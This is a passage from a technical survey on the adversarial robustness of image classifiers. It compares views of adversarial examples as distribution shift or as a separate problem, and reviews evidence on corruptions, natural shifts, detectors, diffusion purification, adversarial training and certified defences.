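Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 4.6 points, although it involved no random noise or blur. Accuracy rose by more than 23 points under shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in poor light, and from 51.1% to 80.2% under glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass. Claim C predicts these gains. But the same network lost about 30 points under the most severe loss of contrast and 32 under the most severe fog. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of these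 losses, since adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 9 points, from 96.3% to 87.3%, in measurements by Yin and colleagues.

Even the improvement in the average depends on how we calculate it. Yin and colleagues also used the benchmark's official score, the mean corruption error. To calculate it, they divided a network's error rate on each kind of damage by that of an ordinary network, averaged these ratios and multiplied by 100. The ordinary network therefore scores 100, and lower is better. The adversarially trained network had higher average accuracy, 81% compared with 77%, but a worse score of 108, because ratios give more weight to damage that the ordinary network handles well. Adversarial training raised the error rate on brightness changes from 5% to 13%, a ratio of about 2.6, and lowered it on glass blur from 43% to 20%, a ratio of about 0.5. The first change is much smaller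 in percentage points but affects the score more.

Protection can also be so narrow that compressing the images removes most of it. On the ImageNet version of the benchmark, Ford and colleagues found that training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEGs, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the most severe noise level, compression reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference.

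The evidence for a shared weakness is stronger for attacks and noise than for attacks and fog. Ford and colleagues also tested several defences that had seemed to resist attacks only because they obstructed the gradient, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Apart from the adversarially trained digit classifier, which resists attacks but handles noise badly, real robustness to attacks and robustness to noise usually occurred together in these experiments.

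### Broad patterns and fine detail

Yin and colleagues explain the mixed results by the kind of visual information each type of damage affects. Fog and low contrast mostly change an image's broad patterns, the large areas of light and dark. Noise changes relatively more of the fine detail, and many kinds of blur remove it. Adversarial training and noise training both teach a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which helps when the damage affects fine detail but hurts when it affects broad patterns.

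They tested this by adding random noise of a fixed Euclidean length, 8, to CIFAR-10 images and varying only which waves it contained. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks when the noise contained only the broadest waves, but the other two did far better when it contained only fine waves.

A second experiment is more convincing because the training involved neither attacks nor noise. Yin and colleagues trained a network that first filtered the finest detail out of every image. It was 87.7% accurate under glass blur, compared with 56.8% for an ordinary network. But it was less accurate than the ordinary network in fog (81.9% compared with 90.0%) and with reduced contrast (69.2% compared with 82.3%). Ignoring fine detail is therefore enough to produce much the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training.

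The attacks that still succeed after adversarial training also fit this account. Attacks on an ordinary network are spread across fine and broad waves, but attacks on an adversarially trained network are concentrated in the broad ones. The trained network is therefore most vulnerable to attacks in roughly the same waves that fog disrupts. This gives some support to the idea of a shared weakness, even though adversarial training made the network worse at handling fog.

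However, this account did not lead to a working defense against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to changes in low frequencies (broad patterns), but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because natural images contain much more of their information in low frequencies. Random noise also lacks the structure of fog, so matching fog's frequencies may not be enough.

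Training on a greater variety of changes worked better. AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations tuned only for accuracy on clean images, raised average accuracy on the benchmark to 86% and improved the official score to 64. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast transformations, which would have overlapped with the test. They also trained networks on every available kind of damage except one, then tested them on the one left out. These networks were more accurate than an ordinary network on 12 of the 13 kinds tried. Several kinds of damage are similar, such as the different blurs, so this partly tests whether protection carries over between similar changes. But the contrast change is not obviously similar to any of the others, and leaving it out of training still raised accuracy on it from the ordinary network's 82.3% to 90.2%.

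### Unaltered photographs

All these corruptions are artificial changes to existing images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* whether robustness to artificial changes also helps with new, unaltered photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts. The models included 78 with standard training and 86 that researchers had tried to make more robust, some by adversarial training.

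Accuracy on the new photographs is a misleading measure of robustness, because models that do well on the standard test set usually do well on other sets too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the standard models, which predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the standard ones. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

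where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. They also measure relative robustness, the change in acc₂ when a model gets a particular treatment, such as adversarial training.

Suppose ordinary models with 70% standard accuracy usually get 58% on the new photographs, and those with 60% usually get 47%. Adversarial training lowers one model's standard accuracy from 70% to 60%, and the trained model gets 50% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness is +3 points, because ordinary models with the same standard accuracy get 47%. Its relative robustness is −8 points, because it would have scored 58% without adversarial training. A useful treatment has to improve both measures.

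The main comparison used ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. These correlations are low partly because hardly any model departed from the curve by more than about two points, which left little variation to predict. But such small departures also count against Claim C. Years of work on attacks and corruptions had produced models that handled those changes much better, yet almost none of them did better on new photographs than their standard accuracy predicted.

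Adversarial training did help with two of the natural shifts, both drawn from short stretches of video. A model's answer counted as wrong if it misclassified any of the frames close to a chosen one. These frames look almost the same to people, so the test is a natural version of an attack with small changes. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. However, their relative robustness was negative on both, averaging −8.5 and −0.7 points for models with the ResNet50 design. They were more consistent from frame to frame, but ordinary models still got more of the worst frames right.

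The other exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model clearly benefited there by both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. A painting often keeps an object's overall shape but changes its texture, so a model that relies less on fine detail may have an advantage. If so, protection carries over when a natural shift affects the same information as the attack, and we should not expect it to carry over to every natural shift.

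Taori and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered internet photographs selected because a particular ResNet-50 misclassified them. These photographs are adversarial examples only under the broad definition. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 got almost none of them right. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Ordinary gains in accuracy therefore reduced this problem quickly, but they have done little to stop small-change attacks.

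*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, for many natural shifts, accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on the new data very well. The relationship can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, because two models with similar accuracy on the original data can differ greatly in accuracy under attack. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also departs from the usual trend, though the correlation was much higher when the noise's variation matched that of the images. Ordinary Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, including those in which images hardly vary. This may explain why accuracy under such noise predicts accuracy under attack well but accuracy on new photographs poorly.

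### Relying on the background

In some cases adversarial training seems to make a model rely more on superficial correlations. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) separates core features, which determine the correct label, from spurious ones, which only tend to occur with it. In a photograph of a camel, the animal's shape is a core feature and the desert behind it is a spurious one.

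They start with a linear model that predicts a number y from an input x by multiplying each feature by a weight. If θ is the list of weights, the largest error an attacker can cause is

|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖.

‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature nearly always have the same value. If a model gives the core feature a weight of 1 and ignores the other, an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can change its output by ε. A model that gives each feature a weight of ½ makes almost the same predictions, but its weight vector has a length of about 0.71, so an attacker who splits the same budget between the two features can change its output by at most about 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favors the second model. But if the spurious feature stops matching the core one, half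 of that model's evidence becomes useless.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by ε at once, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection. Relying on the spurious feature helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the core feature. If its values are three times as large, the model can rely on it entirely with a weight of ⅓, and the attacker can change the output by only ⅓ε.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained with ℓ2 attacks and half with ℓ∞ attacks, on pictures of objects against backgrounds from either the object's own class or a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background no longer matched the class. One ℓ2 network had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. In a similar test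 with land birds and water birds on the wrong backgrounds, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks had a larger loss than ordinary networks.

The networks also did worse than their standard accuracy would suggest on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions. But on corrupted ImageNet pictures, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy was about the same for all the networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts only when the shift breaks a spurious correlation. ObjectNet is weaker evidence for this than the background tests, because it changes the visible shapes of objects as well as their surroundings.

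A spurious correlation can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight colour tint, usually red for half the classes and green for the other half. When the tint was a more reliable clue to the class, networks were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the same tints. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images.

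This complicates the idea that adversarial examples come from superficial correlations. An attacker limited to small changes cannot replace a desert with a forest, so a background can be both superficial and robust. Small attacks exploit fragile patterns, but many patterns that fail in new surroundings are robust to small changes. Adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile patterns, whether or not they are superficial, and may push it towards any other patterns that predict the label.

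More recent theory suggests that this trade-off is not inevitable. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied artificial data in which one feature always indicates the correct label and another does so only part of the time. They trained a linear classifier, used its gradient to attack the training data, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. They then tested it on data in which the unreliable feature did not help predict the label.

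With ℓ∞ attacks and a moderately strong spurious correlation, training on attacked data made the classifier more accurate after the shift. When the correlation was very strong, this happened only if the core feature was easier to learn, meaning that its values for the two classes were further apart relative to their spread. If the spurious feature was easier to learn, the classifier relied on it more. Full adversarial training gave similar results, but only on the same kind of artificial data. In photographs, it is hard to measure how well core and spurious features separate the classes, so the theory does not yet predict whether adversarial training will help or hurt a real model after such a shift.

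### Starting from a large pretrained model

Most of these experiments used networks trained on a single dataset, but developers now often fine-tune a large pretrained model, adjusting it for a particular task. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to classify ImageNet photographs. Before fine-tuning, CLIP averaged 57.4% accuracy on a group of shifted datasets.

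Fine-tuning methods that preserve accuracy on shifted datasets gave almost no protection against adversarial attacks. One of them, WiSE-FT, had 0% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. TeCoA, an adversarial training method, made the model more robust to attacks but reduced its average accuracy on the shifted datasets to 38.0%. Adversarial training also made models less accurate on ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen to fool an earlier network.

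Chopra and colleagues then designed a method, GRACE, to improve accuracy both on shifted datasets and under attack. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. It also favours solutions that still work when those additions change slightly, and keeps the model's internal representation of an attacked image close to that of the clean one. GRACE had 57.0% accuracy on the shifted datasets and 22.4% under attack, while the best robust ImageNet models reach 62% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Still, the result shows that the usual conflict between the two goals depends partly on the training method. It doesn't show that a single technique achieves both, since GRACE needs attacked images during training as well as measures to preserve what CLIP had already learned.

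### Protection against other attacks

Protection against one attack doesn't always carry over to another. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks is typically less robust to ℓ2 attacks than one trained against ℓ2 attacks, according to *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method trains separate copies of a network for different tasks, such as classifying clean images, resisting ℓ∞ attacks and resisting ℓ2 attacks, and regularly averages their parameters into one network.

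A defence against ℓ∞ adversarial examples can be a poor defence against ℓ2 ones, and vice versa, though few people would say the two problems are unrelated. So when adversarial training fails to reduce errors on foggy images, that is only weak evidence that fog errors and adversarial examples have different causes. It is much stronger evidence that they need different training, which is the part of Claim C that matters most to someone building a defence.

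*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether networks that resist attacks on familiar images still resist them when the images or the attacks change. It covers 23 shifts in the images, such as corruptions or new datasets, and six shifts in the attack, where the attacker uses a method that the defender did not train against. Robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) generally drops with these shifts. But across 706 models, robust accuracy on shifted images rose with robust accuracy on familiar ones in an almost perfectly straight line.

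This is consistent with the near-zero correlation that Taori and colleagues found, because they compared robustness to attacks with accuracy on unattacked new photographs, whereas *OODRobustBench* attacks the new images too. Resistance to attacks carries over fairly predictably to attacks on new images, but it does little for accuracy on new images that nobody has attacked. *OODRobustBench* also reports that extra data, data augmentation and some newer designs improved robustness under shift, especially against unfamiliar attacks.

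### Do robust models categorise images as people do?

People cope well with both small changes and unfamiliar pictures, so a robust model might have learned to categorise images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this on four robust ImageNet classifiers, using pictures far outside the limits on changes used in adversarial training. The classifiers were two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4/255.

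For each pair of classifiers, Reznik and colleagues picked two classes from a list of eight, such as lion and race car. An evolutionary search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier labeled the picture a lion with high confidence and the other labeled it a race car with high confidence. The search didn't use gradients, so obfuscated gradients could not affect it. For each combination of classifiers and classes, they kept the three pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most, which gave the 1,008 pictures. Each of the sixty participants judged 168 pictures and reported how sure they were. Every picture received ten judgments.

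The table gives each classifier's agreement with people on the pictures built to set it against another model.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

Each participant's answer matched the majority choice of the others 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so confusing pictures alone do not explain the classifiers' scores. Even on pictures where all ten participants agreed, the classifiers scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

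The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so the four scores have to average about 50%, even on the pictures where participants were unanimous.

Reznik and colleagues reply that no individual classifier had to score 50%. They simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, and that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. If one classifier had scored 86% in the real experiment, the other three would have averaged about 38%. The result therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the others are. It can't show how far all four are from people, because four excellent classifiers that each made a few unusual mistakes would also score about 50% if the search found those mistakes.

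It is fairer to test each of the four classifiers on pictures made to divide the other three. On those pictures, the classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, which is close to the 67.3% average for the 17 robust models that played no part in making the pictures, but below the 81.3% agreement between participants. The 17 models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a single alternative way of categorising the pictures.

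How the pictures were selected probably still affects the 14-point gap. Pictures that two robust models classify differently are likely to be difficult for other robust models, and nobody searched for pictures that people would classify differently from one another. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have individual weaknesses like those of models, which are hard to find because researchers can't run thousands of trials on a person as they can on a model. The gap is good evidence that robust models still differ from people, but it probably overstates how often they would differ on ordinary photographs.

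Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. But all 17 came from near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, so the comparison covers a limited range and includes no ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with digits and CIFAR-10 images in which people usually agreed with an adversarially trained network rather than an ordinary one. Adversarial training may therefore bring a model closer to human judgment at first, but further gains in robustness may not close the remaining gap.

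Reznik and colleagues say the gap arises because adversarial training requires the right answer only within a small distance of each training photograph and gives no direct guidance about pictures further away. Two models can therefore both resist small changes to photographs of lions and race cars, and still disagree about a picture somewhere between a lion and a race car.

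## What has each view led defence researchers to try, and how has it fared?

The two views suggest different defences. If a model fails on attacked images because they are unlike its training data, a defender can try to detect and reject unusual images, or make them more ordinary before classifying them. If adversarial examples are a separate problem, the defender has to train the model against the most damaging small changes or prove that no small change can fool it. Researchers have tried all of these, and the work on random noise has also produced a simple check for defences that don't work.

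### Detecting unusual inputs

Some researchers have tried to detect attacked images, which seems much easier than classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to tell attacked images from natural ones, and most of the others looked for statistical oddities in the images or in the classifier's response to them. Six of the ten did much worse than expected even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Five gave no extra protection against attacks tailored to the detector, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

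One of these defences retrained the classifier with an extra class for attacked images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained classifier and succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, even against attackers who didn't know about it, the defence could catch 70% of attacks only by rejecting 40% of ordinary images.

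Another defence used a separate detector, so an attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner joined the two into a single function with eleven scores. The first ten are the classifier's scores for the ten digits. If Z is the highest of these, and D is the detector's score, which is positive when it raises the alarm, then the eleventh score is

(D + 1) × Z.

As long as Z is positive, the eleventh score is the highest exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack that gives a wrong digit the highest score therefore fools both networks. This attack succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31.

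These detectors had learned to recognise traces of particular attacks. The attacked images came from a different distribution, as stated in Claim A, but the attacker could remove the differences the detectors relied on and still fool the classifier.

Detectors built for naturally unusual images have the same weakness. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested two leading detectors, which assume that a classifier is less confident about images unlike its training data. An attacker can take such an image, for example a handwritten digit shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, and alter it until the classifier confidently labels it a cat. In one set of examples, the classifier's average confidence was 0.53 for unaltered images and 1.00 for altered ones. The detectors caught close to 85% of the unaltered images but missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones.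 Both groups were plainly out of distribution, so a detector that works fairly well on ordinary unusual images isn't necessarily robust to attack.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for these failures. It proves that a detector robust up to a distance ε from an image can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2. A detector is robust in this sense if it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

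If an attacker alters a picture of a cat by ε/2, the new classifier runs the detector on the altered picture and uses its label if the detector accepts it. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search can always succeed, because the original cat picture is within ε/2. It also can't return a wrong label, because every image it covers is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, where the detector never accepts an image with the wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

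The search would take far too long for a deep network, but the theorem is still useful for checking claims about detectors. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. If that were true, Tramèr's method would produce a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, when the best known classifier had about 30%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. For another detector, the maximum change allowed to a handwritten digit was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

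A very slow classifier might really be as robust as these detectors' results imply. Tramèr doesn't rule this out, but argues that data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does, and converting a detector into a classifier needs no extra data. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. The best guaranteed classifier he considered had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255.

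Attacked images may lie off the data manifold, but that doesn't make them easy to detect, which is a serious problem for the most hopeful version of the distribution-shift view. A robust detector would need to locate the manifold accurately enough to withstand a deliberate search for its mistakes, and a classifier that could locate it equally well could resist attacks half as large without a detector.

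### Moving inputs back towards real data

Purification is meant to repair an unusual image instead of rejecting it. PixelDefend was an early example, and Athalye and colleagues broke it. Another was Defense-GAN, which trains an image generator to restore the clean picture, according to *DiffAttack* (2023).

Amich and Eshete (2022) built a defence on the distribution-shift view in *Rethinking Machine Learning Robustness via its Link with the Out-of-Distribution Problem*. On CIFAR-10, an out-of-distribution detector flagged 90% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method and 87% of those attacked with PGD. They trained a second network on pairs of attacked and clean images to translate flagged images back into ordinary ones. Unflagged images went straight to the classifier, so clean accuracy didn't fall.

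In the reported results, the classifier kept 74% of its correct answers under PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.2, more than six times the usual limit, compared with 41% for an adversarially trained classifier. The same design also improved accuracy under natural shifts, from 50% to 86% on darkened CIFAR-10 images and from 47% to 81% on sharpened ImageNet images.

However, Amich and Eshete trained a separate translator for each kind of change, such as dark images or attacks, using examples of that change. The experiment shows that one design can learn to undo several changes if it has examples of each. It doesn't show that solving one problem solves the other, as Claim C requires.

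The test against an attacker who knows about the defence was also weak. Amich and Eshete only reduced the size of the fast gradient sign attack's pixel changes to see whether it could evade the detector. They didn't use the gradients of the detector or the translator, as Carlini and Wagner would have done. The detector flagged even changes of 0.001 per pixel, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Saving the image in the usual format would erase such small changes, so the detector may have been reacting to pixel values that ordinary image files never contain. The 74% is therefore probably too high.

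### Purification with diffusion models

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which became the standard method of this kind. It first adds random noise to the image, according to the formula

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where x is the input, z is Gaussian noise and a is a number between 0 and 1. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result. Adding more noise makes noisy attacked images and noisy clean ones harder to tell apart, so it should bury the attacker's change. But too much noise also destroys the picture, so the defender has to choose a value of a in between.

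DiffPure had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. According to the paper, the method was too slow for real-time use and couldn't handle changes in colour. The colour limitation is a reason for caution about the distribution-shift view, because colour changes are a common natural shift.

DiffPure's robust accuracy of 70.64% was hard to check because an attacker needs the gradient of the whole process, which takes a great deal of memory when the diffusion model runs many times for each image. DiffPure's designers saved memory by using a numerical method that computes the gradient inaccurately. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient through a version of the process with fewer steps and averaged it over 20 random draws. This reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%.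 Another diffusion purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which cleans images without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure with full gradients and got almost the same result as Lee and Kim.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found further mistakes in the gradient code that other researchers had used. They also objected to testing each attacked image only once. DiffPure adds different noise every time, so an image that fails to fool it once may succeed later, and an attacker can resubmit it. They purified each image ten times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier was wrong even once. They also tried a fairer version of the defence, in which the classifier takes a majority vote over the ten purified copies. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed chance by giving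 the attacker the defender's random numbers in advance.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' original test | 70.64% |
| More effective gradients (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% |
| Full gradients (*ADBM*) | 45.83% |
| Majority vote over ten copies (Kassis and colleagues) | 39.45% |
| One error in ten copies counts as a failure (Kassis and colleagues) | 17.19% |
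| Attacker knows the random numbers (*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*) | 16.8% |

The tests used different networks and rules, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. An attacker with one try succeeds roughly half the time, and one who can keep trying succeeds much more often. Even with the majority vote, DiffPure scores well below the 75% achieved by the best adversarially trained model.

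Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, because the purifier's noise easily hides sharp changes to single pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. But the attack limits how different the two pictures look to people, instead of using the usual ℓ∞ budget, so it shows DiffPure failing against a broader range of changes than its designers had tested. *TARO* (2026) also measured 0.0% for two standard purifiers under this attack, and reports that its own purifier is much more robust. That result needs independent tests, given the history of such defences. MimicDiffusion, a recent purifier with a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%, fell to 25.78% with majority voting once Kassis and colleagues computed its gradients properly.

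### What purification really does

DiffPure still does much better than an undefended network, which gets almost nothing right under attack. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves attacked images further from the originals, so DiffPure does not work by bringing them back close to the originals, as one might expect. A typical PGD attack moved a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of 1.08, and purification increased its distance from the original to 3.64. Purification also made the image look less like the original by a standard measure of visual similarity.

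Much of the apparent protection comes from randomness. When Yuezhang and Wei used the same random numbers for the attack and the test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. Attackers usually get around random defences by averaging the gradient over many draws, but this helps only partly here, because the averaged attack may differ greatly from the one that works best against the particular draw used in the test. The correlation between the two was only 0.17.

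The remaining 23.7% comes from what Yuezhang and Wei call compression. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier sends all the images near a clean picture to nearly the same output. They measured this by comparing the distance between two images after purification with the distance before it:

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where f is the purifier and η is a small random change. With little added noise, the ratio was 0.55 and robust accuracy was 0.1%. As they added more noise, the ratio fell to 0.20 and robust accuracy rose to 35.3%. The purified picture may be far from the original, but the attacker can move it only a short distance from where it would have ended up anyway.

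Results from purification defences partly support the off-manifold hypothesis. According to Yuezhang and Wei's analysis, the purifier mainly shrinks changes that leave the data manifold and largely preserves changes along it. Removing the off-manifold part of an attack provides some protection. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers rarely restore the network's original response, and mostly smooth the attacker's change into a consistent direction.

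Kassis and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion that the purifier is vulnerable because it depends on a learned model of natural images, which an attacker with accurate gradients can steer into producing images the classifier gets wrong. Someone who holds the distribution-shift view could answer that a perfect model of natural images would not have this weakness. That may be true, but it would require building a model with no exploitable mistakes, which is the original problem.

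### Checking defences with random noise

The distribution-shift view has been more useful for testing defences than for building them. In Ford and colleagues' tests, defences that only obstruct the gradient did not make models more robust to Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, these defences included compressing images, reducing the number of brightness levels, and randomly resizing and padding images.

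The formula for a flat boundary shows why this check should work. If a defence moves the nearest error from a distance of 0.1 to 0.5, the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong at σ = 0.1 should fall from about 16% to less than one in three million. A defence that only hides the gradient leaves the boundary where it was, so the error rate doesn't change.

The check is also easy to run, because it only requires adding noise to test images and counting the mistakes, whereas finding the true distance to the nearest error is computationally intractable for large networks. Ford and colleagues point out that hundreds of papers on defences had appeared since 2014, but as far as they knew, independent researchers had confirmed the reported robustness of only one defence, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They recommend that designers of new defences also report accuracy on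 noisy and otherwise corrupted images.

A poor result under noise is a warning, but it doesn't prove that a defence fails against attacks. The adversarially trained digit classifier resists small attacks, yet it would have failed the check because it handles noise worse than an ordinary network. A good result doesn't prove much either, since training on noise greatly improves accuracy under noise but gives only moderate protection against attacks. Ford and colleagues also knew beforehand that the defences they checked were broken, so their experiment doesn't show how often the check would reject a defence that works.

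### Training against the attack

The separate-problem view led most directly to adversarial training, which minimises the loss under the worst allowed change. Some versions mix in clean images, so that the loss becomes

α × (loss on the clean image) + (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image),

where α sets the balance between the two.

Detectors and purifiers need some feature that separates attacked images from real ones, and an attacker can try to remove that feature. Adversarial training doesn't depend on such a feature. It computes new attacks as the model changes, so the model can't succeed just by learning the traces of one fixed set of attacks. In 2021, Tramèr called adversarial training the only empirical defence to have stood the test of time.

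Adversarial training also protects mainly against the attacks used in training. Sehwag and colleagues attacked robustly trained networks starting from images unlike the training data, and produced the target label up to four times as often as with attacks on ordinary test images. Including a small number of these attacks in training made the networks more robust to them, even when the starting images came from datasets left out of training. The smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.78%, even when DiffPure processed the images first.

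This record supports the separate-problem view of defence, because the method that targets the worst case has lasted, while most methods that try to recognise or repair unusual images have not. But it is only weak evidence about what causes adversarial examples.

### Proving that no small change can succeed

Even adversarial training offers no guarantee, because someone may always find a better attack. Certified defences prove that no change within a set limit can alter the classifier's answer. One approach is to calculate, layer by layer, every value that the network's neurons could take if the input changed by up to ε. Exact calculation is too slow for large networks, so Wong and Kolter, whose method Sehwag and colleagues tested, enclose the possible values in a larger but simpler shape. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that shape, the image is certified as safe.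 Because the shape also includes values that no allowed change could produce, the method fails to certify many images that are in fact safe. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the best such classifier in Tramèr's 2021 comparison had a certified accuracy of 33%.

Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard form of the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. If the true probability of that answer is p, and p is greater than one half, no ℓ2 change smaller than

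R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer.

For example, suppose that σ is 0.25 and the network calls 99% of the noisy copies of a picture a cat. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 0.58. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.5, all the noisy copies move with it. The worst possible case, whatever the network, is that the boundary between "cat" and everything else is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. The share of copies labelled "cat" then falls from 99% to Φ(2.33 − 0.5/0.25), or about 63%, so "cat" still wins the vote.

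This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict adversarial examples, with p in place of 1 − μ. They used a flat boundary as an approximation, which might be wrong for a particular network. In smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst possible case, so the formula becomes a guarantee. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the network that classifies each copy may still have an adversarial example very close to the clean picture.

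The defender has to estimate p from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is above 93.3%, which guarantees a radius of about 0.37 at σ = 0.25. With 1,000 copies, the bound rises to 99.3% and the radius to 0.62. Certifying a single image can therefore require thousands of runs of the network, which is one reason Kassis and colleagues consider the method impractical.

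Accuracy under noise also limits how many images the defender can certify. To guarantee a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the network has to label about 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly. The network that Ford and colleagues trained at this noise level labelled only 62.2% of noisy test images correctly. If more than 64% of the images reached the 97.7% threshold, the average would be higher than 62.2%, so at most 64% could be certified at this radius, and the real share is probably much lower.

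Smoothing is also badly suited to the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74. To guarantee that radius at σ = 0.25, the network could misclassify at most about two in a trillion noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, it could misclassify one in 4,000, but the noise would hide much of the picture.

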